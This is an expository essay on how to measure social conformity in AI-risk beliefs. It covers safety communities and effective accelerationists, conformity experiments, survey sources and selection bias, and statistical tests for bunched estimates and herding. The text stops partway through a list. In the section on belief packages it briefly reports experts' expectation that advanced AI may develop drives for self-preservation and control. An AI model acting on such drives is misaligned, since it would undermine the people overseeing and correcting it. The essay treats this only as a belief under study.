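# Measuring social conformity in optimistic and pessimistic beliefs about AI risk

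## What conformity would mean in the debate over AI risk

Researchers, investors and writers who follow artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could end human civilisation. Many state their view as a P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These people may not all be estimating the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. There is also no standard method for arriving at a number.

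People who give high estimates of AI risk tend to agree with one another on many other questions, such as how fast companies should build AI and whether anyone could switch it off, and so do people who give low estimates. They may have considered the same questions and reached compatible answers. Some of the agreement may also be conformity, which means holding or stating a view because others in one's group do, beyond what the evidence warrants.

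### The two sides

The safety communities are the researchers, forums and organisations that treat catastrophic AI risk as a serious possibility. Nadia Asparouhova traces their history in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. In 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, the predecessor of LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists" who want to reason with less bias. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, also took up the cause. For years the tech industry gave these groups goodwill but little serious attention. But after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that May leaders at OpenAI,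 Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of extinction from AI.

An optimist camp is a group whose members publicly hold that AI risk is low or that faster development is better. The best known is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a jab at effective altruism. Its pseudonymous founders announced it on Twitter on 31 May and 1 June 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. In July two of them, Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, argued in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe favours forms of matter that capture more energy, that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and that heavy regulation holds civilisation back.

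The movement soon gained wealthy supporters, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) named both authors as "patron saints" and listed "existential risk" among the slogans he said were used to demoralise society. The founders have said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to being guided by fear. Many people who think the risk is small belong to no such group, so a finding about an optimist camp need not apply to them.

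### Belief packages and why they look suspicious

A belief package is a set of opinions about AI that the same people tend to hold together. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and found two packages by looking at which answers were correlated. People who hold the first see AI as an "uncontrollable agent". They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe, and want precautions before deployment. Safety researchers were the most likely to hold this package. People who hold the second see AI as a "controllable tool" that has no goals of its own and that people can always turn off. Only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed replied, so the survey is better evidence that the packages exist than of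 how common each one is.

Andreessen's manifesto is an example from the optimist side, and it covers more topics. Besides arguing that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, Andreessen endorses nuclear fission, free markets and a world population of 50 billion or more, and rejects a universal basic income. Someone could easily want both fast AI and a basic income. It would take a survey of optimists to show that they hold these views together as a group, because the manifesto gives only one person's views.

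Some philosophers are suspicious of packages of beliefs about such distant subjects. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* starts from American politics, where people's views on the minimum wage help to predict their views on whether the police treat African Americans unfairly. The correlation was 0.44 in a sample of 406 people, although neither opinion commits anyone to the other. If one camp were right about every such question, the other would have to be wrong about every one, which is hard to explain. When physicists and laypeople take a difficult physics quiz, the physicists' answers cluster around the truth while the laypeople's scatter. Since ignorance alone doesn't make people converge on the wrong answers, there must be another cause, and an obvious candidate is that people go along with their own side.

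The argument has force only where the opinions are unrelated. Joshi grants that one core error can make a person wrong about many connected things, as when an engineer uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and gets every later calculation wrong. Hedden offers a workable test in *The Rational Partisan*. Two beliefs, A and B, are unrelated if they are probabilistically independent given only the evidence that bears directly on them, leaving aside evidence about who believes what. If E is that direct evidence, then P(A | B, E) = P(A | E), so learning that B is true does not change the probability of A. Much of Field's "agent" package fails this test. Anyone who expects AI to fight for its own survival has a reason to worry about catastrophe even without social pressure.

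### Four explanations of a package

The opinions may follow from one another or from a shared premise. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* says the camps differ mainly over whether markets alone make AI behave well. If so, that question is a crux, meaning its answer would change someone's overall view of AI risk. The e/acc founders also present their package of opinions as deduced, in their case from thermodynamics.

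Alternatively, the members may have seen the same evidence, because they read the same papers or work with the same systems. A third possibility is sorting, in which people join a group because they already hold its views. Finally, members may influence one another. Social reinforcement occurs when approval, repetition or imitation within a group strengthens a view.

These explanations can all be true of the same group. The origins of e/acc are a fair example. In the recorded conversation *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon describes working in physics and having a "cosmic" outlook before meeting the others, which sounds like both a premise already in place and sorting. Verdon then recalls that the friends began mocking effective altruists and AI safety, and says "We bonded over that," which sounds like reinforcement.

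A correlation can't separate the four. Suppose 200 people answer a survey on whether advanced AI will develop drives of its own and whether governments should license the training of the largest models.

| | Supports licensing | Opposes licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to have its own drives | 80 | 20 |
| Expects no such drives | 20 | 80 |

If the answers had nothing to do with each other, each cell would hold 50 people. The correlation here is 0.6, higher than Joshi's figure for wages and policing. Any of these histories would produce the table:

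- Shared premise: of the 100 people who expect drives, 80 reason that someone ought to inspect such a machine before a company builds it. Of the 100 who expect a mere tool, 80 see nothing to inspect.
- Shared evidence: half the respondents have read a report with one chapter on AI drives and another on the successes of licensing in aviation. Each chapter persuades separately. A reader accepts either statement with probability 0.89 and a non-reader with probability 0.11, so the chance that a person's two answers match is 0.89² + 0.11², or about 0.8. That makes 160 people out of 200.
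- Sorting: among the general public the two opinions are unrelated. But people who accept both statements join a safety forum, people who reject both join an accelerationist chat group, and people with mixed views mostly stay away. The pollster recruits from the two groups.
- Influence: the 200 start out evenly spread, 50 to a cell. Over a year, 60 of the 100 people with mixed views make friends in one camp or the other and drop the opinion that doesn't fit, 30 in each direction.

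Field's results raise the same difficulty with real people. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. That could be right, but worried people also have more reason to read the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship, where they could have picked up both the terms and the opinions from one another. Separating these possibilities requires further data, such as what people believed before they joined the fellowship.

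### Informational and normative conformity

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two ways people influence one another. Informational influence leads someone to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads someone to meet another's expectations, usually to win approval or avoid disapproval. Either becomes conformity when it moves a person further than the evidence justifies. A forum member who raises their P(doom) because respected members have high ones, and gives those members' numbers too much weight, shows informational conformity. A member who privately thinks the probability is 5% but says 30% to avoid ridicule shows normative conformity.

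The classic demonstration, *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955), asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. People answering without group pressure were wrong less than 1% of the time. In the experiment, everyone else in the room was an accomplice, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects went along on 36.8% of those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects with one truthful partner erred only a fourth as often. In interviews, some of those who yielded most often said they had decided they were wrong and the group was right. Others had wanted to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. So the same spoken answer could come from either kind of influence. Everyone who yielded also underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason not to rely on asking people whether they conform.

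Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences with a version of Asch's task. Subjects who answered face to face made 7.08 errors on average over two series of 18 judgments, while those who answered from behind partitions, by pressing a button, made 5.92. That is still far more than people make alone. Since the partitions removed much of the social pressure, they concluded that subjects were also using the others' answers as information. In another condition, telling the anonymous subjects that they formed a group competing for theatre tickets was enough to raise the average to 12.47. Errors fell sharply when subjects wrote down their own answers before hearing the others'.

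The effect has lasted, and it extends from line judgments to opinions. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern. Participants erred on 33% of the line judgments, or 25% when correct answers earned money, and conformed on 38% of political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. But they gave these answers aloud to strangers within an hour, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to views on AI that people have formed over years.

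It isn't clear whether AI risk should produce more conformity than judging the length of lines does. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects followed the group more when they had to judge the lines from memory, so uncertainty about one's own judgment seems to increase conformity, and few topics are as uncertain as the future of AI. But Deutsch and Gerard also predicted, without data to test it, that people learn less from others who seem just as unsure as they are. If so, a confident community might produce more conformity than a hesitant one, whatever the quality of its evidence.

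### Why following others can be reasonable

No one has time to check every argument about AI. Deutsch and Gerard found it unsurprising that people treat the judgments of competent people as evidence, much as they would treat a reading from a reliable measuring instrument. It is often sensible for someone who knows little about machine learning to move towards the view of people who know a lot.

How far someone should move toward a group's view depends on how its members reached it. If ten forum members each work through the arguments and estimate the risk at 30%, a newcomer has ten separate estimates to consider. If nine of them copied a respected tenth member, the newcomer has only one but may mistake it for ten. Asch similarly argued that consensus is productive only when each person contributes from their own experience and insight.

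A good track record is another reason to defer. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *ingroup deference*, one participant argues that effective altruists took science-fiction possibilities seriously early on, and that the community's judgment deserves more trust because more and more of these possibilities have since come up. Joshi would accept the principle, but would add that a person who trusts one side on a whole range of unrelated questions must also explain why the other side gets them all wrong.

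A belief that someone holds out of conformity can also be true. Most people believe the earth is round because everyone around them does. Hedden takes the point further with a simple model in which some people copy all of an opinion leader's answers, while the others think independently and each have a better than even chance of being right on any question. With five questions and a 60% chance on each, an independent thinker gets all five right with probability 0.6⁵, about 8%. Any particular set of answers with one mistake has a probability of about 5%, and the set with every answer wrong about 1%. The true set is therefore the most common one among independent thinkers, who cluster around it without any pressure. The other clusters consist of people following leaders. Hedden concludes that finding oneself in a cluster should raise one's confidence in being right about everything.

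Members of every cluster can take comfort from that, so it is of limited use in settling a dispute. The model also assumes that independent thinkers do better than chance and make their mistakes separately. No one can yet check the first assumption for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the second fails if many of them share a false premise. Evidence of conformity does change how much weight a headcount deserves. A thousand people who agree because they copied one another add little to the case for their view, but their copying doesn't make the arguments for it any better or worse.

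### Five markers

A conformity marker is one measurable feature that social reinforcement would tend to produce. To read one, a researcher needs a null model, a calculation of what the data would look like if the effect under test were absent. The five markers, each with its null, are:

- Bunched probability estimates: without conformity, members' P(doom) figures would spread about as widely as those of equally informed people who answered separately.
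- Correlated but unrelated opinions: without conformity, a member's view on one question would be no help in predicting their view on an unrelated one, once shared premises, evidence and sorting are accounted for.
- Low dissent: without conformity, members would disagree in public about as often as they do in anonymous answers.
- Shared phrasing: without conformity, people who agree would still put the point in their own words, apart from technical terms and quotations.
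- Networks of like-minded people: without any pull towards similar people, members would follow and talk to the other side as often as chance predicts, given who is available to them.

Social scientists have terms for two of these. Homophily is the tendency of people in a network to be connected to similar people more often than chance would predict. Low dissent can accompany pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think, so the group can look unanimous even when many have doubts. For bunched estimates, one useful comparison is with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments.

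A conformity signature is a pattern across several markers. It is stronger evidence of conformity than any single marker, because each marker can also appear without conformity. For example, a tightly knit network can form because people seek out others who already agree with them, and estimates can converge because people share a good argument.

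## Choosing the people and the data

Before testing for any marker, a researcher has to decide which records to use and whom to count in each camp. A poor choice of either can create a pattern that looks like conformity or hide real conformity.

The markers need different kinds of data. Researchers need individual answers to test whether members' estimates bunch together or whether their unrelated opinions go together, because an average P(doom) shows neither. They need text in people's own words to measure shared phrasing, and records of who follows or replies to whom to study networks. To measure dissent, they need both public statements and private answers from the same community.

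### Surveys of experts

Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied (Grace, 2025, *FAQ*). The 2024 results were not yet out in October 2025. AI Impacts (2022) told participants in a consent form that it would release an anonymised dataset. In December 2024, it announced a reanalysis of the 2023 answers with open-source code.

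In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed 4,260 responses from AI preprint authors, collected in June and July 2024. They also describe a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which repeated a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025. Repeated questions could show whether people's estimates moved towards one another. The full reports are safer to use than the summaries, since a commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* argued that its summary misdescribed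 the answers on how fast AI will progress.

AI researchers as a whole can't serve as the optimist camp. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But in a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

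### Communities, platforms and public statements

LessWrong users, effective altruists and Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many rationalist readers, all run recurring surveys. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 5,975 people took the blog's survey, and anyone can download the answers of the roughly 5,500 who agreed to share them. The public file leaves out some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly. Social pressure may be strongest on those questions, so a study of conformity would need the fuller file, which researchers can request by email.

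The Effective Altruism Forum also hosts polls. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), members explained their votes under their usernames. One favoured moderate regulation but called the movement's case for extinction risk "much overstated". Archives of the forum give each comment's author, time and net score. The score is a crude measure of approval because +2 could mean two votes in favour, or ten in favour and eight against.

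Effective accelerationists mostly write on X, formerly Twitter, where data is harder to get. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Reddit began charging heavy users of its data the same year. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so anyone can collect its public posts.

Open letters supply the names of people to study. Leaders of AI laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in May 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research.

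| Source | Date | Sample | Camp covered | What is public | Markers it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 (latest results) | 2,778 AI authors | None in particular | Reanalysis code; anonymised data promised in 2022 | Estimates, opinions |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 AI authors | None in particular | Questions, commentary, sample answers | Opinions; phrasing, with the full text |
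| Pew Research Center | 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | None in particular | Summary results | Opinions |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Wave 8, June 2026 | Experts, superforecasters, public | None in particular | Reports on the waves | Estimates, including changes over time |
| LessWrong survey | Recurring | Volunteers from the forum | Safety | Anonymised answers from several editions | Estimates, opinions |
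| Effective altruism survey | Recurring | Volunteers from the movement | Partly safety | Results by level of involvement | Opinions |
| Astral Codex Ten survey | 2025 | 5,975 readers | Mixed, close to safety | About 5,500 individual answers | Opinions; dissent, alongside the blog's comments |
| Summit on Existential Security survey | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Safety | Summary results and selected comments | Estimates, opinions |
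| *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* | August 2025 | Forum members who chose to vote | Safety | Signed comments on votes | Opinions, dissent |
| LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum archives | Continuous | People who post | Safety | Text, author, time, net score | Dissent, phrasing, networks |
| X | Continuous | People who post | Both | Public posts, mostly through paid access | Phrasing, networks |
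| Reddit and Bluesky | Continuous | People who post | Mixed | Reddit restricted, Bluesky open | Phrasing, networks |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,171 company employees | Mixed | Names, jobs, some comments | Networks; phrasing, in the comments only |
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Experts and public figures | Mostly safety | Names | Networks |
| P(doom) lists | Various | Prominent people | Mostly safety | Named estimates | None reliably |

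### Why optimists are harder to study

Several surveys in the table cover only the safety communities, but none covers only the optimist camps. None of the surveys is known to report separate results for people who identify with effective accelerationism.

The closest substitute is O'Donovan and colleagues' question to researchers about whether companies and laboratories should develop AI as quickly as possible. Agreement was more common among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, was inevitable. But these researchers were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, at 5% against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. Someone who wants fast progress may therefore still be worried, so not everyone who agreed should be counted as an optimist.

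Differences in organisation probably explain much of the asymmetry. Safety communities have forums, conferences and funders who must divide up budgets, and their meeting organisers poll attendees to help with planning. Effective accelerationism has no obvious membership list that anyone could use to send out a questionnaire.

This makes a fair comparison difficult. If a researcher compared the safety communities' anonymous answers with the optimists' posts on X, much of the difference could come from the setting, because people write posts for an audience. A better study would compare posts with posts or give both sides the same questionnaire. Adding a question about effective accelerationism to the Astral Codex Ten survey would be an easy first step, although it would reach only the optimists who read that blog.

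### Deciding who belongs to a camp

The simplest way to assign people to camps is to ask them. Self-description doesn't depend on the opinions under study, but some people share a camp's views and dislike its name, and others use the name as a joke. It also helps to ask how involved they are, since an employee has more to lose by disagreeing than an occasional reader. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which covers work by the company AE Studio, pointed out that the effective altruism survey can be used to separate people by involvement. More than 500 of its respondents work for effective altruist organisations.

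Researchers can also choose people by membership or profile labels, such as a job, a forum account or "e/acc" beside a name on X. Labels often come with dates, so researchers can compare what someone wrote before and after joining. But they can be misleading. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for the companies driving AI progress, yet they want governments to be able to slow it. Critics have tied AI Impacts to effective altruism because of its funding, but Grace said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that beliefs there are "more all over the place than people think". People who put a movement's name in their profile are probably among its keenest members, so they may show more conformity than other members.

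Researchers can also group people by their answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues did this with 2,352 AI scientists using latent profile analysis, a statistical technique for finding sets of people who answer alike. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive. Grouping people this way is useful for describing a profession, and it identifies people whom a division into optimists and pessimists would miss.

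Grouping people by their answers can't show whether opinions cluster, because the grouping itself creates clusters. Suppose 800 people answer three yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing a coin. There are eight possible sets of answers, and about 100 people will give each. If we call everyone with at least two yeses an optimist and everyone else a pessimist, each group will have about 400 people. On any one question, about 300 of the optimists will have said yes, but only about 100 of the pessimists. The two groups will appear to hold opposing sets of beliefs, even though the answers were random.

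The same thing happens with probabilities. If a researcher puts everyone with a P(doom) above 50% in one camp, all of that camp's estimates will be above 50%, however independently its members think.

One solution is to assign people to camps using some questions and test them on others. If the 800 people answered a fourth question by tossing a coin, about half of each camp would say yes, and the test would correctly show no package. With real opinions, the new question must also be unrelated to the old ones in Hedden's sense, or the camps may differ on it for purely logical reasons. Self-description avoids most of these problems, so where it is available it is the best starting point, and labels can be used as a check.

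### When respondents choose themselves

People interested in a subject are more likely to attend events about it and answer surveys on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. When AI Impacts asked researchers a similar question in 2023, their median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap is probably due to who chose to attend.

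The AI Impacts survey has faced the same complaint, since only 15% of the people it contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told the magazine that she ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers, and suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might never have opened it.

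We can't rule this out with arithmetic alone. About half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, and they make up 7.5% of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond would have said, so the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

Grace has good reasons for thinking it is far from either extreme. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and AI Impacts paid participants. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the headline figure can hardly be the result of alarmed researchers being more likely to respond.

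That defence works for the median, but tests for conformity depend on the spread of the answers and the correlations between them. If researchers who reject the whole idea of estimating extinction risk stay away, the remaining estimates could be closer together than those of the whole profession. When AI Impacts asked people who had declined the 2024 survey why, only twelve replied. Two said they partly wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI, but twelve people are too few to show how common this motive is.

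A survey's framing could mislead even if everyone answered. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and leaves no room for their other concerns. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named misinformation or jobs.

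This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted 3,718 written answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes coding them by hand and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk would give about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

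The London survey is at least as exposed to self-selection. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4,260 people, 4.3% of the 99,516 invited. Participants were not paid, so indifferent people had less reason to take part.

### When organisers choose the guests

In February 2026, before the invitation-only Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked guests for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers was 25%, and half of the answers were between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5%, the same as the median among AI Impacts' respondents, so practically everyone in the less worried half of the profession was missing from the sample.

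The organisers presented the guests as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One critic accused them of creating an echo chamber by inviting people who already shared a set of ideas, giving them memos by central figures who held those ideas, polling them, and then announcing that leaders agreed. An organiser replied that guests' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many guests had probably answered the poll before reading them. That is a fair answer to the charge about memos, but it doesn't address the choice of guests. Another commenter named five schools of thought that the organisers could have drawn on, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, and a guest judged that about half were decently represented.

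Half of the guests gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for an even chance of AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs. Social pressure could produce such a narrow range, but so could the invitation list, even if the guests had never met, because people who think such AI is far away are less likely to make a career of its dangers.

A high response rate doesn't make a sample representative. Before a 2023 meeting of leading effective altruists, 41 of the 45 people invited completed a survey, but the organisers rightly warned that the results described the people attending, not the movement as a whole.

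### When public figures stand in for members

Lists of published P(doom) figures are convenient, but they select for prominent people who have named a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from eleven people. Their median, using the middle of each range, is 20%, four times the median among AI Impacts' respondents. Ten of the eleven put the risk at 10% or more. The exception is LeCun, at less than 0.01%, and one person's estimate can't show whether optimists' estimates cluster together.

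The figures also differ between lists. One gives 10–20% for Hinton and 46% for Christiano, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for both. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is listed at 10–25%, but he was talking about a broader event than extinction, something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, including through people's misuse of AI.

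Open letters cover more people, but they record only agreement with a fixed text. Signatures can't measure dissent because nobody lists the people who read the letter and refused to sign. The shared text also isn't evidence that signatories phrase their own views alike. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which suggests that some signatories had been holding back. The comments some people added to *Pacing the Frontier* are more informative. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, while others wrote about safety or the public interest.

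Even a sample of ordinary members can be misleading if it includes only those who post. In the Astral Codex Ten survey, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, although the blog's comment section had seemed full of people demanding tougher punishment for criminals.

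## Testing whether probability estimates bunch too closely

We can't tell whether the risk estimates from the Summit on Existential Security were suspiciously close together without knowing how far apart they would have been if each guest had worked out a number alone.

### What independent judges would have said

A simple test compares a camp's members with people outside it who know about as much. Suppose the camp has 50 members. A researcher draws 10,000 random groups of 50 from the comparison sample and measures the spread of each group's estimates. If only 100 of those groups bunch as tightly as the camp does, chance is an unlikely explanation. Sorting could still explain the bunching, as it could at the summit.

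A better test has the same people write down one estimate before a discussion and another afterwards. If the second set is narrower, sorting can't be the cause, because the membership hasn't changed. News that reached everyone in the meantime could still have narrowed the estimates, so the experimenter should also hide other people's estimates from a randomly chosen half of the members. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes randomised experiments on Estimize, a website where financial analysts, other professionals and students forecast company earnings. Experiments were necessary because ordinary records don't show what forecasters would have said independently. The same design would work for P(doom), although even a first private answer may reflect years of reading the same forum.

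Rounding can also make independent people appear to agree. If nine people have private estimates of 6%, 7%, 8% and so on up to 14%, and each rounds to the nearest ten, all nine say 10% without having spoken to each other. People may also choose 1% to mean "very unlikely" or 50% to mean "no idea". A researcher who simulates independent judges as a null model should therefore round each simulated answer to the nearest figure that respondents actually use before comparing the spread of simulated and real answers.

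The wording of the question can have a much larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest in which experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, and it also asked the public some of the same questions. A commenter on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. The odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. If one camp answers in percentages and the other in odds, their spreads can't be meaningfully compared.

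### Percentage points or odds

Even with identical questions, the choice of scale can decide which camp looks more conformist. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Take three optimists and three pessimists:

| | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | 10%, 30%, 60% |
| Range in percentage points | 0.99 | 50 |
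| Lowest odds | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 9 |
| Highest odds | 1 to 99 | 3 to 2 |
| Highest odds divided by lowest | 101 | 13.5 |

In percentage points the optimists are almost unanimous and the pessimists are all over the place. In odds, the optimists disagree far more.

Real answers show a similar pattern. When the tournament asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, the median among 88 superforecasters was 0.38%, so half of them were within four-tenths of a percentage point of one another. But their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of zero. The 15 general specialists in existential risk gave much higher estimates, which mostly differed by a factor of between ten and a hundred. Larger groups tend to have more extreme members, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, but the superforecasters' estimates were clearly far apart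 on a scale of odds.

Odds are usually better than percentage points for detecting conformity, because by Bayes' rule a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds. Suppose some evidence is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who accepts it should move from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 10% to about 53%. If two people start with the same estimate and only one accepts the evidence, their odds will differ by a factor of ten whatever that estimate was, but their probabilities will differ by 0.9 percentage points in the first case and 43 in the second. People with low estimates have very little room to disagree in percentage points, so a test on that scale will nearly always find that optimists conform.

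The odds scale treats the difference between one in a million and one in a billion as enormous, though few people can tell those probabilities apart. It also can't represent an answer of zero. A sensible compromise is to treat all answers below some floor, perhaps 0.01%, as the same, and to set the floor before looking at the data. Comparing each camp with its own earlier, private answers also helps, because its members then start from roughly the same part of the scale.

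### Counting independent judges

Members of a camp may be widely spread and still share a mistake. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, averaging their estimates won't cancel the errors out, and the camp's size exaggerates how much its opinion is worth. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between two people's errors. The formula comes from asking how reliable the group's average is. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. When errors are correlated it rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which is the variance that a smaller number of independent people would produce, and the formula gives that number. Fifty people with r = 0.3 are worth 50/15.7, or about three. Recruiting more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can never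 exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured r for three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives about 1.3).

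The models didn't use one another's answers. Spiro suggests their errors coincide because companies train them on much of the same text and refine them in similar ways. So shared sources can produce a high r without social pressure.

Part of the 0.77 may also come from how Spiro defined an error. It is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose two people who have never met answer "about 50%" to every question. Both will be about 50 points too low whenever the event happens and about 50 points too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will correlate almost perfectly. Hard questions therefore raise r for all forecasters. The human range came from other research, and the comparison would be more convincing if individual humans had answered the same questions.

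Spiro then looked for signs that people had started to copy the models. The test used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between the start of that month and the following February, the community's forecasts tended to move towards the models' later forecasts (r = 0.20). But the community's forecasts also moved towards the correct answers, and once Spiro allowed for this, the shift towards the models was no longer statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed some copying. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

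Nobody can calculate r for P(doom) itself, because calculating it requires known outcomes. A researcher could estimate r from other questions the same people have answered, such as forecasts of AI progress, and assume that their errors about extinction are at least as correlated. That seems likely, because much of the case for and against extinction risk rests on a few shared arguments, but it is still an assumption.

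### A test for herding

Economists have a more precise test for forecasts whose outcomes are soon known. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised it in *Who herds?* (2006) to study financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings. An analyst who herds moves a published forecast away from their private one and towards the consensus, the average of the forecasts already published. Nobody can observe the private forecast, but the test can use the outcomes to detect the shift.

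1. Assume that each analyst's private forecast is unbiased, so that, as Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann explain in their study of housing forecasts, the outcome has a probability of 0.5 of falling on either side of it.
2. Collect the published forecasts that were above the consensus at the time. If analysts are herding, they have pulled these down, and fewer than half will turn out too high.
3. Collect the forecasts that were below the consensus. Herding analysts have pulled these up, and fewer than half will turn out too low.
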